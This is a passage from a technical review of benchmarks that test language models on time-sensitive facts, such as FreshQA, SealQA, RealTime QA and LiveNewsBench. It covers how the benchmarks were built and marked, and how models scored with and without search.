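| Deng and colleagues | Qwen-3-8B with AdapTime | Page | 29.1 | 28.8 |
| Deng and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 with AdapTime | Page | 48.0 | 49.8 |

DeepSeek-V3 did far better on TimeQA with the same method, so it can evidently read an article and work with its dates. Its lower scores on TempReason are probably due in part to pages that don't contain the answer. Differences in wording explain only a little of the gap, since its F1 scores are three or four points higher than its EM scores. Without checking the pages, nobody can know the highest possible open-book score, and a score of 48 could be good.

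Levels 2 and 3 also seem to require much the same skill once a model has the facts. Bazaga and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on level 2 alone, and it scored 81.5 on level 2 and 80.5 on level 3. A copy trained only on level 3 scored 81.0 on level 2 and 81.7 on level 3. Even a copy trained only on TimeQA's hard questions scored 81.3 and 75.5.

Other researchers doubt that reasoning mainly determines these scores. In *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rate questions from TempReason and eight other datasets for 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning and everyday knowledge. They then trained six small models on the questions. The models improved more on questions that depended on knowledge than on those that required logic or calculation. The researchers conclude that such benchmarks "largely reward models for remembering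 how time typically works".

This is weak evidence about TempReason, which supplied only about 5% of the training questions. The ratings are also open to dispute. When Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite rated the same questions, it gave much lower scores for everyday knowledge, because it counted a fact as needed only if the prompt didn't supply it. That seems the better rule for ReasonQA, where the prompt supplies all the facts. The overall pattern held with Gemini's ratings, but the largest gains shifted to knowledge of history and the social sciences.

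### Does level 1 still separate models?

Level 1 no longer separates strong models. Chu and colleagues reused it under the name "Date Arithmetic", and GPT-4 scored 98% in 2023 with no worked examples and 100% with a few. T5-base, a small model, also got every question right after training on 400,000 examples, and TempT5 still scored 94.4 on dates from 2022 to 2040, outside its training range.

Low scores on level 1 can also have little to do with arithmetic. ChatGPT got an EM of 30.5 in Tan and colleagues' test, but Chu and colleagues reported 97% for a slightly later version. Its F1 in the first test was much higher, at 56.7, so many of its answers were partly right. Some may have had the wrong month, and others may have had "November" where the gold answer was "Nov", which EM marks as an error.

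Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, suggest that Date Arithmetic may be too easy, and Abbood and colleagues rated it the least demanding of their ten sets of questions. Zhou and colleagues also found that the rest of TempReason covers a narrow range of difficulty, which makes it less useful for telling good models from very good ones.

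Small models can still fail at harder date arithmetic. *PRIMETIME* (2025) includes a task in which the model adds 250 days to a date, so it must track the lengths of the months. Wrong answers from eight small open models were usually off by more than ten days.

The evidence for larger models is less clear. *TIME* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked models to calculate the time between two dates in a text. DeepSeek-V3 scored 23.8 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 46.4, but a much smaller model trained on R1's answers scored 57.3 on a larger set of the same kind of question. The benchmark scored answers by their word overlap with the reference answers, so some of these differences may reflect how the models worded a duration rather than whether they calculated it correctly.

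## What does FreshQA measure?

FreshQA tests whether a model's answers are correct on the day of the test. People wrote its 600 questions, and half of them have answers that change, so somebody has to keep updating the answer key. Programs generated the questions in TimeQA and TempReason from Wikidata, and the answers to those questions stay fixed. *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA together with FreshPrompt, a method for giving a model search results. In April 2023, GPT-4 scored 28.6% on its own and 75.6% with FreshPrompt.

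### How people wrote the questions

Language-technology researchers, including Vu's team and their colleagues, wrote FreshQA's questions along with online freelancers, who earned $2 per question. They aimed for questions that someone might type into a search engine, preferably about something new or recently changed. They also recorded the year each answer last changed and a web page that supported it. Vu and colleagues then checked every question and added alternative correct answers, such as other names for the same person.

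The benchmark has 150 questions of each of four types. The answers below date from 2023.

- Never-changing: "Who founded Amazon?" Jeff Bezos.
- Slow-changing, where the answer typically changes over several years: "How many vehicle models does Tesla offer?" Five.
- Fast-changing, where the answer typically changes within a year: "What is Brad Pitt's most recent movie as an actor?" *Babylon*.
- False-premise, where the question assumes something untrue: "In which round did Novak Djokovic lose at the 2022 Australian Open?" He didn't play, because of his vaccination status.

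Each type has 125 questions for testing and 25 for developing new methods, so scores are usually out of 500. About a quarter of the overall score therefore comes from facts that are not expected to change, such as who founded Amazon.

"Never-changing" only means that the answer won't change again. One such question asks whether Virginia Woolf's novel about the Ramsay family is in the public domain in the United States. The answer is yes, but it was no until 2023. A model whose training data ends in 2021 could still get it right by identifying the novel as *To the Lighthouse*, recalling that it came out in 1927 and applying the 95-year copyright term.

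Questions can also move from one type to another. In 2023, "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" had a false premise, but it would become a fast-changing question if he remarried. The published percentages are consistent only with 124 false-premise and 126 never-changing questions, so one question had apparently moved by the first test.

Vu and colleagues left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week, because nobody could keep the answer key current. FreshQA therefore doesn't test whether a model can report today's weather or the latest score in a match. The marking guide's examples include a question about whether Tesla's share price is above $200, and the answer to that changes far less often than the price.

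FreshQA's questions have two levels of difficulty. A one-hop question, such as "Who is the CEO of Twitter?", contains everything needed to look up the answer. A multi-hop question needs at least one more step. For "What is the total height of the tallest building in the world?", the model must first identify the tallest building.

### Relaxed and Strict marking

Models answer FreshQA in their own words, often in several sentences, so exact match would reject many correct answers. Vu and colleagues marked each response by hand in two ways, making more than 50,000 judgments. Relaxed marking gives credit if the main answer is correct. Strict marking also requires everything else in the response to be true and up to date.

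These examples from their marking guide show the difference:

| Question | Response, shortened | Relaxed | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many countries are in the United Nations? | 193, as of my cut-off in September 2021 | Correct | Wrong |
| Who was the first footballer to score 100 international goals? | Ali Daei, as of my cut-off in September 2021 | Correct | Correct |
| Who is the latest Formula 1 champion? | Max Verstappen, followed by a biography with several errors | Correct | Wrong |
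| How many times has Jeremy Corbyn been prime minister? | Zero | Wrong | Wrong |
| When did Messi win his second World Cup? | The premise is false, as he has never won one | Wrong | Wrong |

The response that the United Nations had 193 members was correct when Vu and colleagues marked it, but it loses credit under Strict evaluation because "as of my cut-off" leaves open whether the number has changed. The answer about Ali Daei doesn't lose credit for the same words, because he will always be the first player to have reached 100 goals.

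On false-premise questions, an answer has to state that the premise is wrong. "Zero" is true of Jeremy Corbyn, but it doesn't correct the suggestion that he has been prime minister. The response about Messi rejects the premise but wrongly adds that he has never won a World Cup. He won his first in December 2022, so the statement was true in September 2021, and the error could come from old training data.

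Vu and colleagues treat the gap between a model's Relaxed and Strict scores as a measure of hallucination, meaning false or invented statements. This is misleading for models that often mention their cut-off. GPT-4 scored 46.4% under Relaxed and 28.6% under Strict, and much of that gap came from outdated answers and warnings about the cut-off. Only a bare "193" gets full credit, though a user might well prefer "193, as of September 2021".

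Two of the researchers marked the same 100 responses and agreed on 99% of them under Relaxed and 96% under Strict. The team also built FreshEval, which uses a language model to mark responses with the gold answers provided. It agreed with the human markers about 96% of the time in both modes.

A language model used as a marker may have outdated knowledge, which could affect its judgment when the gold answer is newer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested this kind of conflict by replacing FreshQA's gold answers with different ones. The models were more likely to mark answers wrongly on stable facts than on fast-changing ones, perhaps because they had weaker beliefs about the latter. This is mildly reassuring for FreshQA, since its fast-changing answers are the most likely to be newer than the marker's knowledge.

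### FreshPrompt and the test of April 2023

FreshPrompt gives a model search results along with the question. It works as follows:

1. A program enters the question into Google, word for word.
2. It collects the results, including Google's answer box and the related questions that other people ask, and notes the source, date, title and a short extract for each.
3. It sorts the results from oldest to newest and keeps those nearest the end, ten of them in the case of GPT-4.
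4. It puts five worked examples before the results and the question after them, so that the newest information is closest to the question.

The model then answers in one go. It can't run another search if the results are poor.

Vu and colleagues tested all the models on the same day, 26 April 2023. The table shows the Strict scores for GPT-4, whose declared cut-off was September 2021. It also shows the scores for Google Search without a language model, where the answer was the text in the answer box or, if there was none, the extract from the top result.

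| Questions | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with FreshPrompt | Google alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 28.6 | 75.6 | 39.6 |
| Valid premise, knowledge before 2022 | 58.2 | 88.7 | 67.4 |
| Valid premise, knowledge since 2022 | 8.1 | 70.2 | 37.9 |
| Never-changing | 64.3 | 94.4 | 68.3 |
| Slow-changing | 4.0 | 77.6 | 46.4 |
| Fast-changing | 12.0 | 59.2 | 32.0 |
| Valid premise, one-hop | 27.2 | 81.3 | 55.6 |
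| Valid premise, multi-hop | 25.9 | 66.7 | 32.4 |
| False premise | 33.9 | 71.0 | 11.3 |

GPT-4's scores on older and newer knowledge differ so much that its overall score describes neither. It had a 2021 cut-off but still scored 8.1% on questions about knowledge since 2022, partly because some old answers had become correct again. For example, *Succession* was the current holder of the Emmy for best drama series in April 2023, and it had also won in 2020. There were also signs that GPT-4 had seen some text from after its declared cut-off.

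Without search, GPT-4 unexpectedly did worse on slow-changing questions than on fast-changing ones. A likely reason is that a model that adds "as of September 2021" gets no credit under Strict marking, even though the answer to a slow-changing question is often still correct two years later. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, scored 15.2% on the same questions.

Strict marking also inflates the benefit of search for older knowledge. On questions about knowledge from before 2022, FreshPrompt raised GPT-4's score by 30.5 points under Strict but by only 9.9 under Relaxed. Most of the Strict gain therefore came from fixing errors outside the main answer.

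The number of search results mattered much more than their order. GPT-4 scored 61.4% with one result, 70.6% with five, 75.6% with ten and 77.6% with fifteen. To test the order, Vu and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the extracts, without sources or dates. It scored 74.8% with the newest last, 74.0% with Google's top result last and 72.4% with a random order. On the 500 questions, going from the worst order to the best added 12 correct answers, while going from one result to fifteen added 81.

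Google handled false-premise questions poorly, since it usually looks for text that matches the question without disputing the premise. Vu and colleagues also tried telling the models to check the premise before answering. With FreshPrompt, this instruction raised GPT-4's score on false-premise questions from 71.0% to 77.4% and barely changed its overall score. GPT-3.5 improved from 36.3% to 59.7% on those questions, but its overall score fell from 56.0% to 35.2%. Its score on never-changing questions fell from 80.2% to 38.9%, presumably because it began to reject true premises.

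### Keeping the answers current

FreshQA is meant to be updated "weekly or upon request", according to the project's page, FreshLLMs. A May 2025 copy of that page on ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists 54 versions dated between 26 February 2024 and 6 May 2025. That is close to one a week, although there was none for almost seven weeks from 18 December 2024. Updates continued until at least 21 April 2026, the date of the version used in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026).

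A FreshQA score means little without the dates of the test and the FreshQA version used. If the answer key is old, a model loses points for up-to-date answers, including those it finds by searching. A newer key can also lower the score of a model that hasn't changed. For example, a model without search that always names *Babylon* as Brad Pitt's most recent film loses the point once the key lists a later one.

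Vu and colleagues therefore advise researchers to use the latest version and to run their tests soon after its release, but not everyone can do this. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) used 49 FreshQA questions that were both fast-changing and multi-hop. Of these, 33 referred to 2025 and 16 to earlier years, so some of the answers had probably changed by the time the study came out in October 2026.

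Yang and colleagues told the models that the date was 21 April 2026, the date of their FreshQA version, and set the search tool to exclude anything published later. The answer key and the search results therefore refer to the same day, no matter when they run the test.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Yang and colleagues mainly studied how false information in search results affects models, but they also tested them without search and with accurate results. Without search, fourteen models scored between 37.6% (GPT-OSS-20B) and 69.5% (Gemini 3.7 Flash), with an average of 54.7%. For the six models also tested with accurate search results, the average rose from 52.7% without search to 94.2%.

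In *Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (2026), Aboah Boateng, MacDonald and colleagues at the delivery company DoorDash compared ways to connect models to search engines and report a much smaller benefit from search. The five models they tested averaged 56.4% without search and 72.6% with their makers' own search tools. Claude Sonnet 4 gained the most, going from 52.6% to 75.2%.

| Source | Models | Questions | Without search | With search |
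|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vu and colleagues | GPT-4, FreshPrompt | 500, Relaxed | 46.4 | 77.8 |
| Aboah Boateng and colleagues | Average of five | 500, Relaxed | 56.4 | 72.6 |
| Yang and colleagues | Average of six | 418, no false premises | 52.7 | 94.2 |

None of the five models that Aboah Boateng and colleagues tested did as well with search as GPT-4 had in 2023. Models and search engines are unlikely to have become worse. An outdated answer key could explain the lower scores, because it would count up-to-date answers found through search as wrong. Differences in marking or in how the models handled false premises could also explain them. The dataset description gives the number of questions but no version date, so readers can't tell how much of the difference comes from the key.

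Yang and colleagues' 94.2% is also easier to reach than the same score on the full benchmark, because they left out all false-premise questions and 14 yes-or-no questions. Still, it suggests that when the dates match, even fairly small models can answer nearly all of FreshQA's ordinary questions by searching.

### SealQA: when searching is not enough

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) designed *SealQA* as a test that models couldn't pass by copying the top search result. The team included Tu Vu, who had led the work on FreshQA. They wrote questions for which a search engine returns conflicting, misleading or unhelpful pages. Each question took more than an hour on average, and six researchers spent eight months on the whole benchmark.

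Seal-Hard has 254 questions, of which 31% are never-changing, 44% slow-changing and 25% fast-changing under FreshQA's labels for how often answers change. Only about 4% have a false premise. Pham and colleagues treat Seal-0 as the main set. It contains 111 of these questions, which five models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, failed in every one of 10 to 15 attempts. Those models score 0% on Seal-0 because of this selection, so only other models' scores are informative. In a third set, LongSeal, the model has to find one helpful document among many misleading ones.

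| Model | Seal-0, no search | Seal-0, search | Seal-Hard, no search | Seal-Hard, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 22.4 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5 | 15.3 | 43.2 | 37.8 | 63.8 |

GPT-5's scores may be slightly too high. Pham and colleagues tested it after publishing the benchmark, so it could have found the questions and answers online. The table includes no models released in 2026.

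People found the questions hard too. Five researchers who hadn't helped write them tried a sample of 50, with unlimited use of Google and up to 15 minutes per question. They averaged 38.8%, and the best scored 64.0%.

Adding search results through FreshPrompt halved DeepSeek-R1's score on Seal-Hard, although in 2023 the same method had helped GPT-4 with every type of question. The effect depended on the age of the fact. DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 0% to 5.4% on questions about 2025 but fell from 35.6% to 14.8% on questions about the years before 2024. The model could already answer many of the older questions, and misleading pages apparently led it to change correct answers to wrong ones. GPT-4.1 gained 5.5 points with ChatGPT's own search tool but lost a little with FreshPrompt, so the search method also matters.

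Poor search results explain only part of SealQA's difficulty. GPT-4.1 scored just 48.0% even when Pham and colleagues gave it only the pages that supported the correct answer. A low score can therefore reflect weak reasoning as well as missing or outdated knowledge.

SealQA needs upkeep for the same reason as FreshQA, and Pham and colleagues promised to review its answers regularly. They have evidently continued to do so, since 21 of the 64 fast-changing questions in the version used by *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* referred to 2026.

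### RecencyQA: how soon will the answer change?

A model that can search still has to decide when to do so. It helps to know that the name of the European Central Bank's president will probably stay the same for years, while a live score may change within minutes. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) introduces RecencyQA, which tests this judgment. For each question, the model estimates only how soon the answer will change, choosing from 12 classes that run from "within an hour" to "never".

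For some questions, the rate at which the answer changes varies. "Who is leading the Olympic medal table?" may have a new answer every few hours during the Games and then no new one for years. Piryani and colleagues call such questions non-stationary. If the answer changes at a steady rate, as with the date of an annual conference, the question is stationary. RecencyQA has 4,031 questions, of which 2,910 are stationary and 1,121 non-stationary. Some come from FreshQA, PAT-Questions and SituatedQA, an earlier set of questions whose answers depend on time or place. The language model Llama 3.3 wrote the rest.

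Llama 3.3 also labelled the questions. It classified each one 13 times, and its most frequent choice became the gold answer. Three other models voted on whether the question was stationary, but if Llama's 13 choices differed, the researchers counted the question as non-stationary regardless of the vote. This rule is questionable, since a model's answers may differ simply because it is uncertain. Llama then wrote a short context for each question, such as a sentence placing it during the Olympics, to make one rate of change clearly correct.

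Six graduate students checked 240 of the questions with their contexts. Their majority choice matched the gold class for 76% of the questions and was within one class for 81%. They agreed with 78% of the labels for stationarity. Roughly a quarter of the gold answers are therefore open to dispute, and a model could be marked wrong for giving the answer most of the students chose.

The best of six models, Gemma 3 27B, chose the exact class for 52.05% of the questions when given a few examples. Qwen 2.5 72B was within one class for 81% of the questions, the same share as the students, who were given contexts that the model was not. Models seem able to estimate roughly whether an answer will last for days or years, but they are poor at choosing between neighboring classes, where the gold answers are also least certain.

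Adding the context helped most with non-stationary questions. Gemma's accuracy rose from 41.5% to 49.4% on these questions but stayed at about 56% on stationary ones. Piryani and colleagues conclude that context often harms performance on stationary questions. Their accuracy figures only weakly support this, since context raised accuracy on stationary questions in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

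The hardest test gave Gemma the same non-stationary question with two different contexts, each calling for a different class. Gemma was right 46.7% of the time with one context and 45.1% with the other, but got both right for only 14.8% of the questions. If the two results were independent, that figure would be about 21% (0.467 × 0.451). The lower result suggests that Gemma often gave the same class for both contexts, which would make it right for only one.

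## How do benchmarks built from the news work?

News articles are dated and report facts that earlier models could not have learned. Researchers have built benchmarks from them in two ways. Some benchmarks use an archive of old articles and give a model one period of news at a time. Others use a live feed to produce new questions every week or day, which models answer while the news is recent. Most live benchmarks replace their questions, but FreshQA keeps its questions and updates the answers.

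### StreamingQA: replaying the news

*StreamingQA* (Liška, Kočiský and colleagues, 2022) uses about 11 million English news articles published between 2007 and 2020. Each article has a publication date, and each question has a question date, the day someone might ask it. One question, dated 30 May 2020, asks what Donald Trump calls his plan to speed up the development of a COVID-19 vaccine. The answer, Operation Warp Speed, comes from an article published on 19 May, so a model whose news data ends in March lacks the information to answer.

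All the test questions have dates in 2020. About half draw on an article from the month before the question date and test whether a model has taken in recent news. The rest draw on articles from any time since 2007 and test whether a model forgets old facts as it learns new ones. One of them asks which soft drinks company sponsored Mark Webber's racing team in 2010 (Red Bull).

A language model wrote 27,620 of the test questions and people wrote 8,758. The model was given an article and a phrase from it, and wrote a question with that phrase as the answer. Programs then removed poor questions, including any that contained their own answer and any whose answer didn't appear in the top ten Google results. Three annotators had to agree that a question was factual and clear. Other annotators answered it from the article, so each question has three gold answers.

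Liška and colleagues trained a closed-book model on the archive, so they knew its cut-off exactly. They trained one version on articles up to the end of 2019, continued training a second month by month on the articles of 2020, and trained a third from scratch on everything up to December 2020. They also tested FiD, the best model in TimeQA's original tests, which retrieved 64 passages from the archive to answer each question. The table gives F1 scores on the questions generated by the language model.

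| System | Recent questions | Older questions |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book, trained to the end of 2019 | 18.2 | 15.8 |
| Closed-book, updated monthly through 2020 | 22.9 | 14.9 |
| Closed-book, retrained on everything | 23.9 | 15.0 |
| FiD, new articles in the search index only | 56.2 | 45.8 |
| FiD, new articles in the index and model updated monthly | 57.8 | 47.0 |
| FiD, not updated but given the right article | 72.7 | 72.1 |
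| People | 77.4 | 78.1 |

Most of the benefit of updating comes from adding new articles to the search index. When the index stopped a quarter before the questions, FiD scored 34.1 on recent questions. Adding that quarter's articles raised the score to 56.5 without any change to the model. Updating the model as well added 1.6 points, or about three on the questions that people wrote. The closed-book model forgot little with monthly updates, losing less than a point on older questions.

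Giving FiD the right article raised its score on recent questions by another 16 points, so its remaining errors came more from searching than from reading. Adding the dates of questions and articles to the search tool cut the median gap between the articles it found and the right one from 1,101 days to 41.

StreamingQA suits researchers who train a model themselves and control what text it is given. The benchmark can't test a current commercial model on new facts, because its news articles end in 2020.

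### RealTime QA: a weekly quiz

Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *REALTIME QA*, started a live feed in June 2022. It took its questions from weekly news quizzes that people had already written for readers of CNN, USA Today and The Week. One week went as follows:

1. The three websites published their quizzes, with about ten multiple-choice questions each.
2. At 3 am GMT on Saturday, the researchers collected the questions with a script and posted them.
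3. A program entered each question into Google, restricted to articles from the same three outlets, and shared the top ten results. Entrants could use these articles or find their own.
4. Six models run by the researchers answered immediately, as a baseline for other entries.
5. Other teams could submit answers until the next Saturday, when a new set of questions replaced the old one.

Many of the questions ask about the present, such as "Covid-19 vaccinations in the US began for which age group this week?" The answer on 24 June 2022 was children under five. In the first six weeks, the best baseline's scores held steady or rose for about 24 hours after the questions appeared, then fell considerably as the search results became less specific to the week the questions asked about.

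The next table covers 1,470 questions from 17 June 2022 to 2 June 2023. GPT-3 was OpenAI's main language model at the time, and RAG is a smaller model trained to answer from retrieved passages. "Fresh news" means the top five articles from Google.

| Model | What it reads | Multiple choice | With "none of the above" | Free answers (EM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Question only | 39.1 | 35.3 | 9.7 |
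| GPT-3 | Question only | 44.9 | 34.1 | 15.3 |
| RAG | Wikipedia from 2018 | 27.4 | 24.8 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | Wikipedia from 2018 | 43.9 | 35.8 | 13.3 |
| RAG | Fresh news | 46.9 | 37.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-3 | Fresh news | 66.5 | 58.4 | 34.6 |

Fresh news more than doubled GPT-3's score on free answers, while the old copy of Wikipedia slightly lowered it. The questions were easy for people with access to Google, and the researchers got 96.7% of a sample of 300 multiple-choice questions right.

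### Why closed-book scores were above zero

GPT-3 had no information about the week's events when it answered closed-book, but it still got 44.9% of the multiple-choice questions right. Part of the reason is that some questions didn't need recent information. One began with the news that Microsoft had retired Internet Explorer that week, and then asked in what year the browser had first appeared. Another asked for the hottest temperature ever recorded in Britain. Kasai and colleagues put the share of such questions at 10% to 12%, based on the first four weeks. They kept them in because real users ask this kind of question too. (The British record fell a month later, so even that answer didn't stay out of the news for long.)

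Guessing explains more of the score. The test counted the option the model rated most probable as its answer, so the model could never decline to answer. With four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so a model that knew 12% of the answers and guessed the rest blindly would score about 34%. GPT-3 did better than that, so it could probably also rule out implausible options. When the researchers replaced one option at random with "none of the above", its score dropped to 34.1%.

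GPT-3 scored 15.3% closed-book when it had to give free-form answers, which are much harder to guess. That score is close to the share of questions that needed no recent fact, and a few lucky guesses could explain the difference.

### Where the errors came from

Kasai and colleagues read through the free-form answers that GPT-3 gave with fresh news in the first six weeks. They judged 52% of the answers correct and attributed 34% to retrieval errors and 13% to reading errors, so the search had failed to supply the needed article in nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers. EM for the same six weeks was only 28.7%, because many answers that the researchers accepted were not exact matches.

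When the search failed, GPT-3 tended to give an old answer without any warning. One question from 8 July 2022 asked which head of state had announced his resignation that week. The gold answer was Boris Johnson, although he was head of government, not head of state. Google returned articles from August 2021 about Andrew Cuomo's resignation as governor of New York, and GPT-3 answered "Andrew Cuomo". Without search, it named Shinzo Abe, who had resigned as Japan's prime minister in 2020.

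### The end of the feed

RealTime QA stopped adding questions in January 2024, according to *UnSeenTimeQA* (2024), so newer models can learn its answers in training. A later version of GPT-4 could answer far more of the 2023 questions from memory than an earlier version could. The old questions can still help researchers locate a model's cut-off, because they are dated. To run such a test, *NeoQA* (2025) extended the set to September 2024 with 660 questions from the same quizzes.

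*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial chatbots on a similar feed for two weeks in February 2026. Each day, the language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote 150 multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC reports in six languages, and the chatbots answered them using their own search tools. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 95.6%, though it may have had a small advantage because it wrote the questions. Grok 4 scored 95.0%, GPT-5 85.0% and GPT-4o mini 69.0%.

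All the chatbots except GPT-4o mini scored far above GPT-3's 66.5%, but the multiple-choice format still inflates their scores. With search turned off, they scored 51% to 61%, compared with 20% for random guessing among five options. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options from one day's questions, scores fell by 16 to 17 points on average. Retrieval failures caused over 70% of the errors, about the same share as in RealTime QA. Because each chatbot came with its own search tool, the scores measure complete products rather than the underlying models.

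### LiveNewsBench: new questions from a pipeline

RealTime QA depended on quiz writers and researchers who collected the questions every Saturday. Language models can now do both jobs cheaply. *OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that turned one day's news into 2,350 multiple-choice questions for $4.21. Four students judged 92% of a sample to be clear and unambiguous. One question they rejected was "When was George Foreman born?", written the day after the boxer died. It has the same fault as the Internet Explorer question, since the news prompted it but the answer is old.

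Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026), in *LiveNewsBench*, wanted harder questions that a model could answer only by searching several times. Their pipeline, published in February 2026, has these steps:

1. A program takes major events from Wikipedia's daily list of current events.
2. GPT-4.1 turns each event into a search query, and a search engine finds reports from about 100 chosen outlets. After GPT-4.1 removes irrelevant articles, about five remain per event.
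3. GPT-5.1 writes a question that requires information from more than one of the articles.
4. GPT-5.1 answers the question again from the articles. The pipeline drops the question if the two answers differ.
5. GPT-5.1 checks the question against the rules, which exclude answers that might change and questions that older knowledge could answer.
6. A person accepts or rejects the remaining questions until 200 have passed.

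The person rejected about 15%, so the automatic checks miss a fair number of bad questions. But this hardly affected the results. Six models also answered the full test set of 340 questions, including unchecked ones, and their scores differed by at most about five points from their scores on the checked set. The first release cost about $700. It includes over 600 training questions, and its test questions concern events of November and December 2025. Zhang and colleagues promised a new release every quarter.

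They tested the models without search, and then with a common set of tools that allowed up to five searches and five page visits. They also tested two models with the search service that the maker sells.

| Model | No search | Common tools | Maker's own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0 | 84.5 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0 | 82.0 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5 | 74.0 | 90.0 |
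| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5 | 60.5 | – |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.5 | 49.5 | – |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 14.0 | 48.0 | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.0 | 27.0 | – |

The low scores without search show that memory contributes little. On FreshQA, by comparison, Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.3% with no internet access. The correct answers that models still give without search seem to be mostly good guesses. When one question asked which US agency had carried out a strike on a Venezuelan dock, several models correctly answered the CIA, presumably because of its history of covert operations.

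With the common tools, every model has the same search engine and the same limits, so the differences in score come from how well each model searches, reads and follows instructions. Some of these differences have little to do with the news. Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, formatted its search commands incorrectly on 44% of the questions. The last column measures the model and the search service together, and the service can matter more than the model. GPT-5.2 scored 16 points higher with its maker's search service than with the common tools, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42 points lower with its own maker's service. Zhang and colleagues couldn't explain the difference because neither company reveals enough about how its service works.

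LiveNewsBench is designed to avoid questions whose answers change, so it tests whether a model can find a new fact but not whether it can detect that a new fact has replaced an old one.

### Answers refreshed by running code

*Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) takes the opposite approach. Its benchmark, RT-QA, keeps the same questions and recomputes the answers. Each question comes with a short Python program that extracts the current answer from a particular website. One question asks whether there are any performances tomorrow at the National Centre for the Performing Arts in Beijing. Its program found none when the researchers ran it on 31 October 2025, and three when they ran it a day later.

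RT-QA has about 320 questions in Chinese, on subjects such as finance, weather and sport. An agent built on Claude 4.5 received a website's address, wrote a question and a program, and compared the program's output with a screenshot of the page. It produced a program in 71% of attempts, and 96.3% of those programs passed a human check. This reduced the human work per question from about four hours to three minutes.

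People then wrote harder versions of many questions by replacing a name with a description. "Beijing" might become "the city that hosted the HICOOL 2025 summit", so a model has to identify the city before it can look up the weather there. The same program supplies the answer to both versions.

Websites change their layout, and about 5% of the programs stopped working during the test period. A second agent repaired them. Keeping the answer key up to date still requires maintenance, but agents can do most of it.

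Eight models took the test on six consecutive days in January 2026, with each program running at the same time as the models. Doubao-Seed-1.8 did best with 46.5%, followed by GLM-4.7 with 45.2% and Claude 4.5 with 43.0%. GPT-5.2 scored 41.0%, and Qwen3-235B came last with 30.7%. DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 30.1% to 41.6% overnight, more than sampling error alone can explain. Because results vary from day to day, a single day's score is less reliable than the number of questions suggests.

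All eight models had the same search tool, page reader and instructions, so the ranking mainly reflects differences between the models. The scores themselves depend on the whole set-up. For example, changing only the instructions raised Qwen3-235B's score from 16.0% to 30.6%.

About 45% of the failures involved gathering information. In 20% of failures, the model relied on the extracts in the search results and never opened the page. Another 20% involved dates. One question identified Shenzhen through an event in October 2025 and asked which exhibitions were starting at the city's museum "this month", meaning January 2026. The model worked out the city but searched for exhibitions in October.

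Zhou and colleagues argue that a clear reminder of the current date fixes this kind of mistake, but their evidence is weak. On questions with one extra step, accuracy was 40.2% without the reminder on 15 January and 40.4% with it on 20 January. On the hardest questions, accuracy fell from 44.1% to 37.3%.

*LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) applied the same idea to finance. Its programs query a professional financial database, which avoids the problem of changing web pages. A daily job updates the answers without a person or language model. Over three days, 70% of the answers changed. Even with some tolerance for rounding, the previous day's answer was wrong for more than half of the questions.

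Six models using ordinary web search scored between 70.9% and 76.7%. These scores aren't comparable with those on RT-QA, because the questions and tools differ. The correct answers come from a database that the models can't use, so a model may fail because the right figure is hard to find online.

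## When does a model's knowledge really end?

A declared cut-off is a single date, but models rarely know everything before it and nothing after it. Their knowledge usually fades over several months or drops in steps.

### Which version of a page does a model know best?

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) estimates effective cut-offs without asking the model any questions. Instead, it tests which past version of a Wikipedia page the model predicts best. In early 2021, the page on Messi gave his club as Barcelona, and in 2022 it gave Paris Saint-Germain. A model that trained mostly on copies from early 2021 should predict the Barcelona version better.

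The usual measure of this is perplexity. For a text of N tokens, it is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens))

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better. The test has four steps:

1. Collect the 5,000 most-edited Wikipedia pages in monthly versions from April 2016 to April 2023.
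2. Compute the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version.
3. For each month, discard the highest and lowest 2.5% of the results and average the rest.
4. Take the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cut-off for Wikipedia.

The low point can be shallow and last many months, so Cheng and colleagues advise treating the result as a range of dates. The method also needs the probability of each token, which makers of commercial models often don't reveal. It measures how familiar a page's wording is to the model, not whether the model can answer a question about the page.

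Three older open models, Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, were trained on the Pile, which includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020. As expected, they were best at predicting Wikipedia versions from that month. RedPajama's training data includes a copy from March 2023, but the model was best at predicting versions from mid-2019, almost four years older.

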